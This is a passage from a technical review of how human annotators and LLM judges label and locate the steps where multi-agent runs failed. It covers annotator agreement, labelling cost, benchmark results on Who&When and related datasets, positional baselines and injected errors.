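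Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement to differences in threshold. To call a conversation grounded, an annotator has to check every value in a long deduction, and some annotators are stricter than others about what counts as made up. A consistently stricter annotator will report a higher rate of grounding errors from the same conversations, and labelling more conversations won't remove the difference.

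The debate study by Pitre and colleagues looks more reassuring at first. Three annotators each labelled 200 failed debates, choosing as many labels as applied. Their agreement was 0.82 on the six broad categories and 0.73 on the narrower labels, measured by the Jaccard index:

J = labels both annotators chose / labels at least one of them chose.

The Jaccard index isn't corrected for chance, and chance agreement is high here because two of the broad categories apply to most failed debates. Two annotators who assigned the six categories at random, but as often as the automatic labels do, would have a Jaccard index of about 0.5. Corrected for chance in the way kappa is, 0.82 would be only a little above 0.6. Pitre and colleagues don't break the figure down by category, so we can't tell from it how well people agree on the use of evidence.

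Before seeing the taxonomy, the annotators also described each failure in their own words. The researchers could match 93.4% of these errors to a narrow label and 98.1% to a broad category. This is good evidence that the taxonomy covers the errors people notice, but not that annotators agree, because two people can notice different errors that both fit it.

### Why a revision rate isn't agreement

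Deshpande and colleagues had reviewers check labels that an annotator had already assigned. The reviewers changed 5.63% of 444 spans in the software runs and 5.31% of 697 spans in the question-answering runs. The researchers take these low rates as evidence of high agreement between annotators, but they report no kappa.

A reviewer who sees the first annotator's label starts from that label. Many labels are defensible even if the reviewer would have chosen differently, and leaving one alone takes less effort than replacing it. The reviewer can also easily miss an error that the annotator missed.

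Suppose two annotators work separately and each flags 29 of 100 spans, but only 20 spans are flagged by both. They disagree on 18 spans, and their kappa is 0.56. Now suppose both hold the same opinions as before, but the second annotator reviews the first one's labels instead of working separately. If the second annotator objects only to the five least plausible labels, the revision rate is 5%.

Most spans contain no error, which also keeps the rate of changes low. The percentages correspond to about 62 changed spans out of 1,141. If 29% of the reviewed spans contained errors, as in the full dataset, the reviewers would have changed up to 19% of about 330 spans with errors. The share would be lower if some of the changes added labels to spans that had none.

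Language-only hallucinations were among the labels that reviewers changed most often, making up 20.83% of the changes in the software runs and 23.08% in the question-answering runs. Tool-related hallucinations made up another 12.5% in the software runs. These are shares of the changes, so they partly reflect how common each label was. Language-only hallucinations were probably also hard to label because they are supposed to conflict with real-world knowledge, and the annotators didn't check facts outside the run.

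Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, expected their annotators to look outside the run. If an agent browsed the web and failed to find something, the annotator had to visit the pages to see whether the information was there. This shows whether the agent ignored the information or the website lacked it, but it makes annotation harder. The researchers divided the 184 failure logs in their dataset, Who&When, among three experts. Each expert named the agent at fault and the decisive step, and marked between 15% and 30% of these labels as uncertain.

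That range measures the experts' doubt about their own labels, not disagreement between them, since an expert can be confident and still differ from a colleague. The experts discussed the uncertain labels until everyone agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. They then checked one another's work. For most of the confident labels, this was the only check, and it was the same kind of review that Deshpande and colleagues used.

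### What a label costs

One reason for relying on review is the time it takes to label every run twice. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run, or 62.5 hours to read all 170 once. Three labels per run would have taken about 188 hours, which helps explain why only 30 runs received them. Who&When's three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

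Marking every error in a run takes longer than finding one. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators spent about 30 minutes on a question-answering run and 40 on a software run. Each of the four verification rounds added 20 minutes, bringing the total to roughly 110 minutes for a question-answering run and 120 for a software run. The whole dataset took nearly 280 hours, most of it spent on verification.

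Resolving annotators' disagreements about a run can take about as long as reading it. For MAST, six experts each spent more than 20 hours on the original 150 runs, or at least 48 minutes of expert time per run. Resolving the disagreements on 15 runs took about 10 more hours, or 40 minutes per run.

### Labels that start from a model's draft

To save time, some research groups have language models propose labels for people to check. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro write out a solution to each question, given its correct answer. Language models then used these solutions to suggest where each run went wrong, and annotators verified the suggestions. The researchers later tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the finished labels.

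Experiments on other labelling tasks show why this is risky. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), experts' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a larger, pre-registered experiment with 410 crowdworkers on subjective tasks. Seeing the model's suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model's F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher when measured against these assisted labels than against unassisted ones.

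The size of the effect on AgentHallu is unknown, but it is probably smaller because the annotators knew the correct answers and could trace an error back through the run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 13 models tested, but GPT-5 did worse than its smaller version, so any advantage from the drafts wasn't uniform. The earlier filtering also put Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 at a disadvantage, because it removed runs on which they and two other models had agreed.

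Drafts can inflate agreement between people too. If two annotators see the same suggestion and each independently accepts it without much thought in 70% of runs, they will agree on 49% of runs for that reason alone. The annotators who reached 77.9% agreement on the step had not yet discussed their answers, but they had seen the suggestions. In *LongRCA Bench*, where agreement was 40.3%, a model summarised the agent's activity but didn't suggest which step caused the failure. The runs were also much harder to search, so the comparison can't show how much the suggestions mattered.

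*TRAJDEBUG* reports how often each model's proposed step matched the final human label. A high match rate could mean that the proposals were right or that annotators deferred to them. Separating the two requires a control group that labels the same runs without seeing the proposals, as in the two experiments. In *SearchAuditor*, a model proposes the suspicious parts of each run and a single annotator makes the final decision, so there is no second human label to compare.

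*ReCast* (2026) relied even less on people, who reviewed only 384 of its 1,496 labelled failed runs, about a quarter. The labels for the other 1,112 come from the votes of three language models. In 346 of these, only two of the three votes supported the chosen step.

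## Can a language model find the step where a run went wrong?

A person needs 20 minutes or more to find the mistake in a failed run, so several research groups have tested whether a language model can do it. In the first large test, published in 2025, GPT-4o read each log in full. It identified the agent at fault in just over half of the runs, but the right step in fewer than one in seven. Models released in 2026 do better on the same runs, but they still miss the exact step in at least two-thirds of them. They score much higher on errors that researchers planted, probably because those are easier to spot.

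### Who&When and the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues ran the 2025 test on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems (*Who is Introducing the Failure?*, 2025), and each contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from a hand-built system derived from Magentic-One. They are about three times as long, averaging 28.8 calls to the language model compared with 9.6 for the generated systems.

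The labels mark each run's decisive error, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues define formally. Let Z(T) be 1 if the run T succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let T⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from keeping everything before step t, replacing the action at step t with a correct one, and letting the system continue from there. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(T) = 0 and Z(T⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1,

and the label goes to the earliest such step:

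t* = min { t : Z(T) = 0 and Z(T⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 }.

The agent at fault is the one that acted at step t*.

Suppose an agent has to report a company's revenue for 2021. At step 2 it opens the wrong company's report, but it notices and switches at step 4. At step 6 it misreads a table and takes the figure for 2020, and at step 9 it gives that figure as its answer. Correcting step 2 would not change the answer, because the agent recovered from that mistake. Correcting either step 6 or step 9 would lead to the right answer, so the definition has to specify the earliest such step.

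The definition treats the outcome of a correction as fixed. But a language-model agent might succeed on one attempt after a correction and fail on the next, and the definition doesn't specify how often it has to succeed. In practice, labellers rarely re-run the agent to check. Those who followed this definition for *TRAJDEBUG* instead read the log and judged what a correction would have done, and the paper describes this as the practice in earlier work too.

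### Three ways to read a log

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three procedures. In the whole-log procedure, GPT-4o receives the task and the complete log and identifies the agent and the step in a single reply. In the step-by-step procedure, it receives the log one step at a time, judges after each step whether that step contains the decisive error, and stops the first time it answers yes. In binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the error and repeats this within the chosen half until one step is left.

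The researchers tried each procedure with and without giving GPT-4o the correct answer to the task. The table shows the percentage of runs in which GPT-4o named the right agent or the right step.

| Runs | Procedure | Agent, with answer | Agent, without answer | Step, with answer | Step, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated systems (126) | Whole log | 54.3 | 51.1 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
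| | Step by step | 35.2 | 26.0 | 25.5 | 15.3 |
| | Binary search | 44.1 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 16.6 |
| | Random guess | 29.1 | 29.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| Magentic-One (58) | Whole log | 55.2 | 53.4 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| | Step by step | 34.5 | 32.8 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| | Binary search | 51.7 | 36.2 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| | Random guess | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The whole-log procedure named the right agent most often but the right step least often. On the shorter logs, it found the step in about 16 or 17 of the 126 runs, whereas random guessing would find about 24. When they weren't given the correct answer, all three procedures did worse than guessing on these logs. A judge can do worse than chance if it favours the wrong kind of step, for example by picking the step where a failure becomes visible instead of the one where it began.

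The Magentic-One scores are too coarse to rank the procedures, since 3.5% is two runs and 8.8% is five. No single procedure achieved both of the study's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. The first is the whole-log average over the four conditions, and the second is the step-by-step average. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 and concluded that even these weren't accurate enough for practical use.

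A simple calculation shows why reading a log in pieces doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that, in the step-by-step procedure, the model wrongly flags a sound step with probability f and correctly flags the decisive one with probability d. To name an error at step k, it must first pass k − 1 sound steps, so its chance of success is

(1 − f)^(k−1) × d.

Suppose a model checks the steps in order and stops at the first one it flags. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and catches 80% of errors, it has a 65% chance of finding an error at step 5 and an 18% chance of finding one at step 30. Binary search needs far fewer decisions, but it can't recover from a wrong one. A log of 64 steps takes six halvings, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time finds the step in 0.8⁶, or 26%, of runs.

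GPT-4o dates from 2024. *ReCast*, from October 2026, tested two of the procedures with three models released in 2026. It used 182 of the 184 runs and counted only the agents' own actions as candidate steps. These are its percentages for identifying the exact step.

| Model | Procedure | Generated systems (124) | Magentic-One (58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Whole log | 27.4 | 18.4 |
| | Step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 |
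| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Whole log | 22.0 | 10.3 |
| | Step by step | 29.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Whole log | 26.6 | 3.4 |
| | Step by step | 32.3 | 17.2 |
| None | Random guess | 16.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's whole-log score is about double GPT-4o's on the generated systems and more than triple it on Magentic-One. The comparison is approximate because the two studies prepared the logs differently. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what a judge could do at the end of 2026.

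Even the score for random guessing varies between studies of the same runs. For the generated systems, it was 19.1% in the original study, 16.4% in *ReCast* and 11.9% in *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). The two later figures come from actual random draws, so chance explains some of the spread. In *CatchBench*, the methods tested on these runs, including LLM judges, scored between 4.8% and 45.2%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always picking the first or last step works well on some benchmarks, so random guessing can also be too weak a baseline.

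### Long logs and near misses

Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse as logs grew longer, and that length affected its step score more than its agent score. Liu and colleagues saw a similar decline on AgentHallu, their benchmark of runs containing hallucinations. GPT-5 found the decisive step in 40.3% of runs with five steps or fewer, but in 23.9% of runs with 11 or more.

Part of that decline occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random pick among the steps is right 20–33% of the time in AgentHallu's shortest group of runs, which all have at least three steps, and at most 9% of the time in its longest. GPT-5 scored at most about twice the random rate on the short runs and more than two and a half times that rate on the long ones. Long runs are harder to diagnose, but the raw scores exaggerate how much the model's ability declines.

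Newer models still do poorly on very long logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5 on the real-world runs of LongRCA Bench, where even human annotators usually disagreed about the step. GPT-5 named the right agent in 51.0% of these runs and the right step in 5.2%. On AgentErrorBench, a set of 200 failures with human labels, it scored 37.9% for the agent and 14.6% for the step. The first GPT-4o results also showed lower accuracy for the step than for the agent.

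Requiring an exact match is strict, because a developer who starts reading one or two steps away from the error will probably still find it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues therefore also scored answers that came within a few steps of the label. This tolerance raises scores, but it also raises the chance of a lucky guess. If an answer can be off by five steps in either direction, up to 11 steps count as correct, and a random pick from a 50-step log succeeds up to 22% of the time.

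### Which errors can a judge locate?

A judge has a harder task on AgentHallu than on Who&When because it doesn't know whether the run went wrong. It has to decide whether the run contains a hallucination and, if so, name the responsible step. Liu and colleagues tested five proprietary models from 2025, each of which read the whole run at once. The table shows how often they found the responsible step in a hallucinated run.

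| Model | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | User's mistake | Tool use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 43.8 | 15.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 29.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
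| Random guess | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, and in 14.6% of those where the error was in tool use. The 11.6% for tool use in the paper's abstract is the average of the five models. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool-use errors are hard to locate because the judge has to track how the agent's calls change the environment. The kinds of mistake may also matter, because in nearly a third of the tool-use runs the agent left out a call it should have made, so there was no step to point to.

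The planning and retrieval columns are more informative about grounding errors, because more than half of the planning errors are made-up facts and more than half of the retrieval errors are distorted summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro located about a quarter of the planning errors and nearly half of the retrieval errors. GPT-5 located slightly more of the planning errors but far fewer of the retrieval errors, so the best model for locating made-up facts may not be the best for locating distorted summaries.

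In the same study, GPT-5 exceeded the 41.1% when it read the runs step by step. Its score rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, though it used 3.4 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes). DeepSeek-V3.1 improved even more, from 19.0% to 35.9%. Reading step by step made little difference to how well the models judged whether a run contained a hallucination at all.

Deshpande and colleagues set a broader task in TRAIL, where the judge has to list all the errors in a run and give the location and category of each. Location accuracy measures only whether the locations match the annotators' labels, and joint accuracy requires the categories to match too. The table gives percentages for the five strongest of the eight models they tested.

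| Model | Web research: location | Web research: joint | Coding: location | Coding: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 preview) | 54.6 | 18.3 | 23.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025 preview) | 37.2 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| o3 | 53.5 | 9.2 | Log too long | Log too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4 | 4.7 | Log too long | Log too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint accuracy was 18.3% on web research and 5.0% on coding. These figures understate how well the judges found errors, because joint accuracy also requires the right category. On the web-research runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both located more than half of the errors but usually categorized them differently from the annotators. On the coding runs, the judges got most of the locations wrong too.

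Length explains some of the difference. Coding logs average about 617,000 tokens for GPT-4.1, more than twice the average for web-research logs, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Location accuracy tended to be lower on longer logs, with a correlation of −0.38. *SAFARI* argues that loading a whole log is a poor method even when the log fits, because it dilutes the model's attention.

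More reasoning helped a little. When Deshpande and colleagues lowered o3's reasoning effort from high to medium to low, all of its scores fell. The scores on both benchmarks date from 2025, and current models would presumably score higher.

### Does a fuller log help?

The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything it had read before writing. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, this prevents developers from reliably diagnosing at least 21% of the 184 failures. The omission is especially serious for grounding errors, because without the evidence set Eₜ, nobody can tell whether an agent ignored a result or never received it.

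To measure the effect, the researchers built TraceElephant from 220 failed runs. Of these, 85 come from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, 91 from Magentic-One, and 44 from SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes software. Each step's record includes the agent's complete input, and each run comes with metadata such as the task, the agents' instructions and a description of the system.

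The researchers then removed parts of the record and had GPT-4o diagnose the same runs. They tested the whole-log procedure and a searching judge, which could look up the input and output of individual steps before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Contents of the log | Whole log: agent | Whole log: step | Searching judge: agent | Searching judge: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
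| Everything | 62 | 28 | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata | 55 | 21 | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 54 | 18 | 56 | 19 |
| Outputs only | 51 | 16 | 54 | 17 |

The full record raised the searching judge's step accuracy from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, or about 29 of the 220 runs. The 76% improvement reported in the paper is relative. Only the contents of the log changed, so this is good evidence that missing information causes many wrong diagnoses. But some of the gain was inevitable, because the annotators labelled the runs from the full record, and a judge can't find an error that only the missing inputs reveal.

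Even with all the available information, the searching judge found the step where the run went wrong in only 30.3% of runs. Letting it re-run the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy only to 33.3%. Withholding the task's correct answer lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 26.1%.

In Magentic-One's runs, GPT-4o found late errors much more often than early ones. When the researchers put the decisive steps in chronological order and divided them into three equal groups, GPT-4o found 8% of the earliest, 19% of the middle and 52% of the latest. A bad plan can look reasonable until something fails much later, whereas a late error is more likely to contradict something nearby in the log.

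GPT-4o's accuracy also varied with the kind of work. In Captain-Agent's runs, it correctly blamed the data-processing agents in 53% of cases but the web agents in 22%. A crashed script leaves a clear trace, but a search result can be ambiguous, so a judge may have more trouble noticing that an agent misread it.

TraceElephant's labels also follow a different rule from Who&When's. They mark the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and a mistake doesn't count while another agent still has the job of catching it. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 4 and a checking agent lets it through at step 6. The correct label is step 6 under TraceElephant's rule but step 4 under Who&When's, because correcting the invented fact would have prevented the failure. A judge that picks step 4 would therefore be scored as correct only on Who&When.

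The newer scores on TraceElephant are surprisingly low. In *ReCast*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Luna found the step where the run went wrong in 14.9% of Captain-Agent's runs and 8.2% of Magentic-One's when it read the whole log. With the same procedure, GPT-4o had scored 29.4% and 25.2% when it was given the correct answer, and 22.4% and 23.1% when it wasn't. The newer model is unlikely to be a worse judge, and *ReCast* used its own prompts and log processing, so the difference probably comes from the input the two models received.

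The best procedure also differs between studies. The whole-log procedure was the worst of the three on Who&When, but with GPT-4o on TraceElephant it found 28.1% of the steps, compared with 16.7% for step by step and 12.9% for binary search. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that the fuller logs made the later step-by-step prompts too long for GPT-4o to use effectively. With GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step was again better, at 29.4% for Captain-Agent and 15.9% for Magentic-One. The best procedure therefore seems to depend on the model and on how much text each step contains.

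### Failures with a known cause

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids having to estimate what a correction would have done. It starts from a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and inserts an error there. If the run then fails, the inserted error is the cause, because the same run succeeded with the original action at that step. In the notation above, the corrected run T⁽ᵗ⁾ is the original run, so Z(T⁽ᵗ⁾) = 1 by construction. The paper produced 12,326 failed runs this way, from 26 existing benchmarks and three modalities, including text.

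*ReCast* tested the three newer models on 1,251 of the text runs. When the models went through the log step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna found the inserted error in 63.6% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 62.2% and Qwen3.5-27B in 60.3%. When given the whole log, they found it in 33.3%, 26.0% and 21.1% respectively, compared with 25.7% for random guessing.

Random guessing does so well because the runs have few candidate steps, typically about four. To compare benchmarks with different chance levels, we can correct the scores for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. GPT-5.6 Luna's corrected step-by-step scores are 51% on *Who&When Pro*, 19% on the generated systems in Who&When and 14% on the Magentic-One runs in Who&When. Having shorter runs therefore doesn't explain the higher score, and the inserted errors must be easier to find for some other reason.

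One likely reason is that inserted errors can be recognized by their wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained a classifier that reads each step's reasoning in isolation. The classifier found the error in 95–100% of runs from the two agent systems that record their reasoning, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the runs from one of them. Naturally occurring errors seldom stand out like this. For example, an agent's misreading of a table usually looks correct until someone compares it with the table.

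The dataset's 12,326 runs may also amount to far fewer independent tests. Researchers can insert many different errors into the same successful run, and the resulting failures share the steps before the error. Zhao and colleagues left the dataset out of *CatchBench* partly because its documentation doesn't show which failures came from the same run.

*VERSE* (2026) also inserted known faults into successful runs. On 1,354 runs with one fault each, its diagnostic system identified the exact message at fault in 36.9% and came within one message in 57.3%. The difference was largest in the 90 runs where the fault was the deletion of a decisive file edit. The system identified the labelled message in only 4.4% of those runs but came within one message in 87.8%. As with the missing tool calls in AgentHallu, the mistake was an omission, and the system could usually identify only a message next to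 where the missing edit belonged.

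## What do step-finding scores measure?

Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method chooses the same step as the label. It depends on how well the method finds errors, but also on where the labels tend to fall, how the labellers defined the faulty step, and how they decided it caused the failure. In one set of failed customer-service runs, always choosing the last step matches the label 96% of the time. On Who&When, the best current models clearly beat rules like this, so their scores reflect some ability to read a run.

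### Scoring well without reading the run

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* uses τ-bench's simulated shop and a similar simulated airline. In both, an agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state. To find the decisive step of a failed run, the researchers replayed the agent's changes to the database and checked after each one whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. They labeled the first change that made this impossible as the decisive step.

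Most failures contained no such change. The agent stopped while the task was still achievable, often by handing the customer to a human. For these omissions, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, either the handover or its last step that used a tool.

This convention puts nearly all the labels at the end. With Llama-3.1-8B as the shop's agent, the label fell on the last step in 106 of 110 failed runs (96%). A method that reads the agent's internal activations was right in 13 runs (12%), and no tested method came close to the 96% that always picking the last step would score. Thirteen of the runs have only one step, so the method could not get those wrong and must have missed the label in all 97 others.

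The study therefore reports a method's lift over position:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best positional rule.

Each candidate rule picks a fixed position in the run, either the first, middle or last step. The researchers choose the best rule on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and average over many splits. In the shop runs, the activation method has a lift of about −85 percentage points. A positive lift is evidence that a method used the run's content, but a negative lift doesn't show that the method ignored it, because the method may have been detecting a different kind of step from the one labelled.

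In the longer runs of a Llama-3.1-70B airline agent, the LLM judge GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases and matched the label in only 6. GPT-4o apparently picked early causes, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. The researchers then prompted another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, to treat the point where the agent gives up as the decisive step of an omission. They tested this prompt only on airline runs.

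| Airline agent | Failed runs | Judge, original prompt | Judge, told the convention | Always the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 14 (41%) | 29 (85%) | 30 (88%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | 2 (5%) | 12 (31%) | 26 (67%) |

The judge's first score in the upper row is 14, again equal to the number of single-step runs. Most of its apparent failure came from not being given the convention. But the new prompt also includes a hint about the answer's location, so the improvement doesn't show that the judge analyzed the runs any better.

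The 96% depends heavily on omissions. In a larger set of 596 failures by the 8B agent, replay confirmed a decisive step in 36% of airline failures and 2% of shop failures. When the researchers scored only the 38 failures with a confirmed step, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. Qwen2.5-7B made damaging changes more often as the airline agent, and always naming the last step was right in only 15% of its failures.

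Position also matters on Who&When, but less. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the 126 runs from generated systems, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the 58 Magentic-One runs. When the researchers allowed any fixed step number, naming the second step scored 26.0% on the generated systems, slightly more than GPT-4o's best result in the original 2025 test. Six of ten published results on Who&When clearly beat the best of the three simple rules. The highest, 51.6% on the generated systems, is also nearly twice the score from always naming the second step.

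Zhao and colleagues give further evidence that step-finding scores can reflect real ability. They tested eleven LLM judges on the generated systems, and GPT-5.5 found the labelled step in 45.2% of runs, 29 points better than always naming the first step (95% confidence interval about 18 to 41 points). The two weakest judges, Mistral-Small and Nova-Micro, scored slightly below that baseline. In later tests outside the main comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% and GPT-6 Astra up to 50.0%, well above the 32% that the best of *ReCast*'s three models reached on nearly the same runs.

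Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% in both of its attempts, but in 9 of the 126 runs it named a different step the second time. A developer who asks once about a single run can therefore be less certain of the answer than the matching scores suggest.

### When two labels disagree

Barke and colleagues took 44 of their failed runs from Who&When and relabelled them, marking the critical failure, from which the agents didn't recover, instead of the decisive error. They describe one run in which the two labels are 30 steps apart.

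The agents in that run needed information from a paper. Who&When marks step 3, where the web-browsing agent couldn't access the documents. The coordinating agent later passed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the paper but at step 33 tried to open it with an invented file path, and the run never recovered. Barke and colleagues label step 33 as the critical failure and classify it as an invention.

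They argue that Who&When's diagnosis is wrong because the agents recovered from the problem at step 3. That doesn't quite refute the diagnosis, because if the browsing agent had opened the documents at step 3, nobody would have needed to download the file, and the invented path might never have come up. Both labels may be correct under their own definitions. But the choice between them changes a count of grounding errors, since one label is for a failed visit to a website and the other is for an invented path.

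Suppose, for example, that an agent has to work out the average daily attendance at a three-day conference in 2023.

| Step | What the agent does | Would correcting it save the run? | Does the agent recover from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Misspells the conference's name and misses a page that states the daily average | Yes | Yes, it finds the total in an annual report |
| 6 | Takes the total for 2022 from the report instead of the one for 2023 | Yes | No |
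| 7 | Divides that total by three with a calculator | No, the total is still wrong | – |

The decisive error is at step 2 and the critical failure is at step 6. Under the τ-bench convention for omissions, the label would go to step 7, the last tool call. A judge that always picks the misreading at step 6 would score 100% or 0% on such runs, depending on which of these labels the benchmark uses.

Many runs also contain several errors that a labeller could reasonably choose. Of the 143 runs that *Structural Baselines Matter* examined in the TRAIL data of Deshpande and colleagues, 81% have more than one annotated error. A judge may therefore get no credit for finding a real error.

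### What would a correction have changed?

Because an agent may succeed on one attempt after a correction and fail on the next, it makes more sense to ask how much the correction raises the chance of success:

effect of step t = P(success if step t is corrected) − P(success if step t stays as it was).

Suppose that in the conference example the agent succeeds in 50% of attempts if someone corrects the misspelling at step 2, and in 40% if nobody does. For the misreading at step 6, it succeeds in 90% with a correction and 5% without. Correcting the misspelling adds 10 percentage points and correcting the misreading adds 85, so the misreading matters far more. But a labeller who corrects each step in turn, lets the agent continue once, and marks the first correction that leads to success will mark step 2 half the time and step 6 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9).

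More attempts would help, but small effects need a lot of them. With 20 attempts with the correction and 20 without it, the standard error of the 10-point difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20) ≈ 0.16,

or 16 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Labellers who only imagine the correction avoid this cost, but they have to guess both probabilities.

The database replay avoids the randomness by applying the known correct actions after each step. It tests whether success was still possible, which is easier to determine than whether this agent would have succeeded. The replay can therefore show that success is still possible long after the agent has become almost certain to fail.

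Even this test depends on what counts as recoverable. *Structural Baselines Matter* stopped each of 198 failed coding runs after every step, applied the known fix and ran the software's tests. By this standard, only 7.6% of the runs ever became unrecoverable. When "recoverable" meant just that the fix could still be applied to the altered files, 52.4% did.

### Do injected errors resemble natural ones?

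Labels for injected errors, such as those in *Who&When Pro*, don't depend on an imagined correction. But researchers who let the altered run continue only once can still mistake a chance failure for an effect of the change. An agent that normally completes a task in 80% of attempts will fail 20% of the time even after a harmless change.

Injection also starts from tasks the agent has shown it can do, while natural failures often come from tasks that are too hard for it. The larger worry is that an inserted error may leave traces, such as the recognizable wording in *Who&When Pro*. Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for using injected errors as evidence:

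- The error corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- A simple rule that exploits the way the researchers made the error can't find it.
- The altered runs otherwise resemble unaltered ones.
- The labels don't depend on any detection method.
- People confirm that the result is a real error.

They then tested their own data, which they had made by editing the records of successful coding runs to create two faults that closely resemble grounding errors. In a "stale-state read", a step relies on an old version of a file, much like an agent that ignores a newer observation. In "dropped grounding", the researchers remove a link between a step and the earlier result it needs, leaving the step unsupported.

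The edits were easy to spot because they broke a regular pattern in how steps link to earlier ones. A rule that checked for the break found them perfectly. A simpler rule, picking the step with the longest backward link, found 70% of the stale reads, compared with 3% for random guessing.

For a second version, Zhao and colleagues changed a value in the record of a τ-bench run and recomputed the links, which removed the obvious trace. They found only 16 places for a stale read, in 6 of 660 runs. They couldn't establish whether this version met the first three conditions, and no one had yet confirmed that its errors were realistic. They therefore excluded both versions from their evidence about how well methods work. Their tests show that an exactly labeled error can be artificially easy to find, though not that all injected errors are unrealistic.

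### Does a model know more than it answers?

A low score could also mean that a judge has the relevant information but doesn't use it. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this with seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model runs from Who&When and recorded its internal activations at the end of every step. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these activations to tell the labelled step from the others. On new runs, they took the step the probe scored highest as its answer.

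They also tried to get this information into the model's own answers with a method they call grafting. Attention heads are the parts of a model that control which earlier text it draws on. The researchers found heads that mostly attended to the labelled step in the training runs. On a new run, they picked a step by a vote among these heads, then strengthened the signal for that step in other heads that strongly influence the output. The table shows the range of step accuracies across the seven models, using the best of three prompts for each.

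| Runs | Prompting | Probe | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated systems | 11–24% | 37–48% | 22–38% |
| Magentic-One | 4–18% | 18–29% | 11–29% |

Grafting beat the best prompt for every model on both sets of runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have more information about the faulty step than their answers include.

Part of the gap may also come from step position. The probe learns from labelled runs, whereas the prompted model sees no labels. Activations can encode how far into a run a step comes, so a probe could learn that labels are common near the beginning. The choice of attention heads could reflect the same pattern. The study doesn't compare the probe with a positional rule, but always naming the second step scores about 26% on the full set of generated systems, which is higher than any of the seven models scored by prompting. A probe trained only on step numbers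 would show how much of the advantage comes from position.

The test sets were also small. The reported percentages suggest 63 runs from generated systems and 28 from Magentic-One. On the generated systems, the best probe score is then 30 of 63, which is clearly better than 26%, but the lowest is 23 of 63, which isn't. The researchers trained a separate probe at each of two points in every layer, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose which one to report. If they chose it by its score on the test runs, the results are too high.

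The experiment also does not show that large models contain information about the labelled step that their answers leave out. With prompting alone, GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52.4% of the generated systems' runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39.3% of the Magentic-One runs. Both scores are higher than that of any small model's probe on the same runs.

### How early can a monitor catch a failure?

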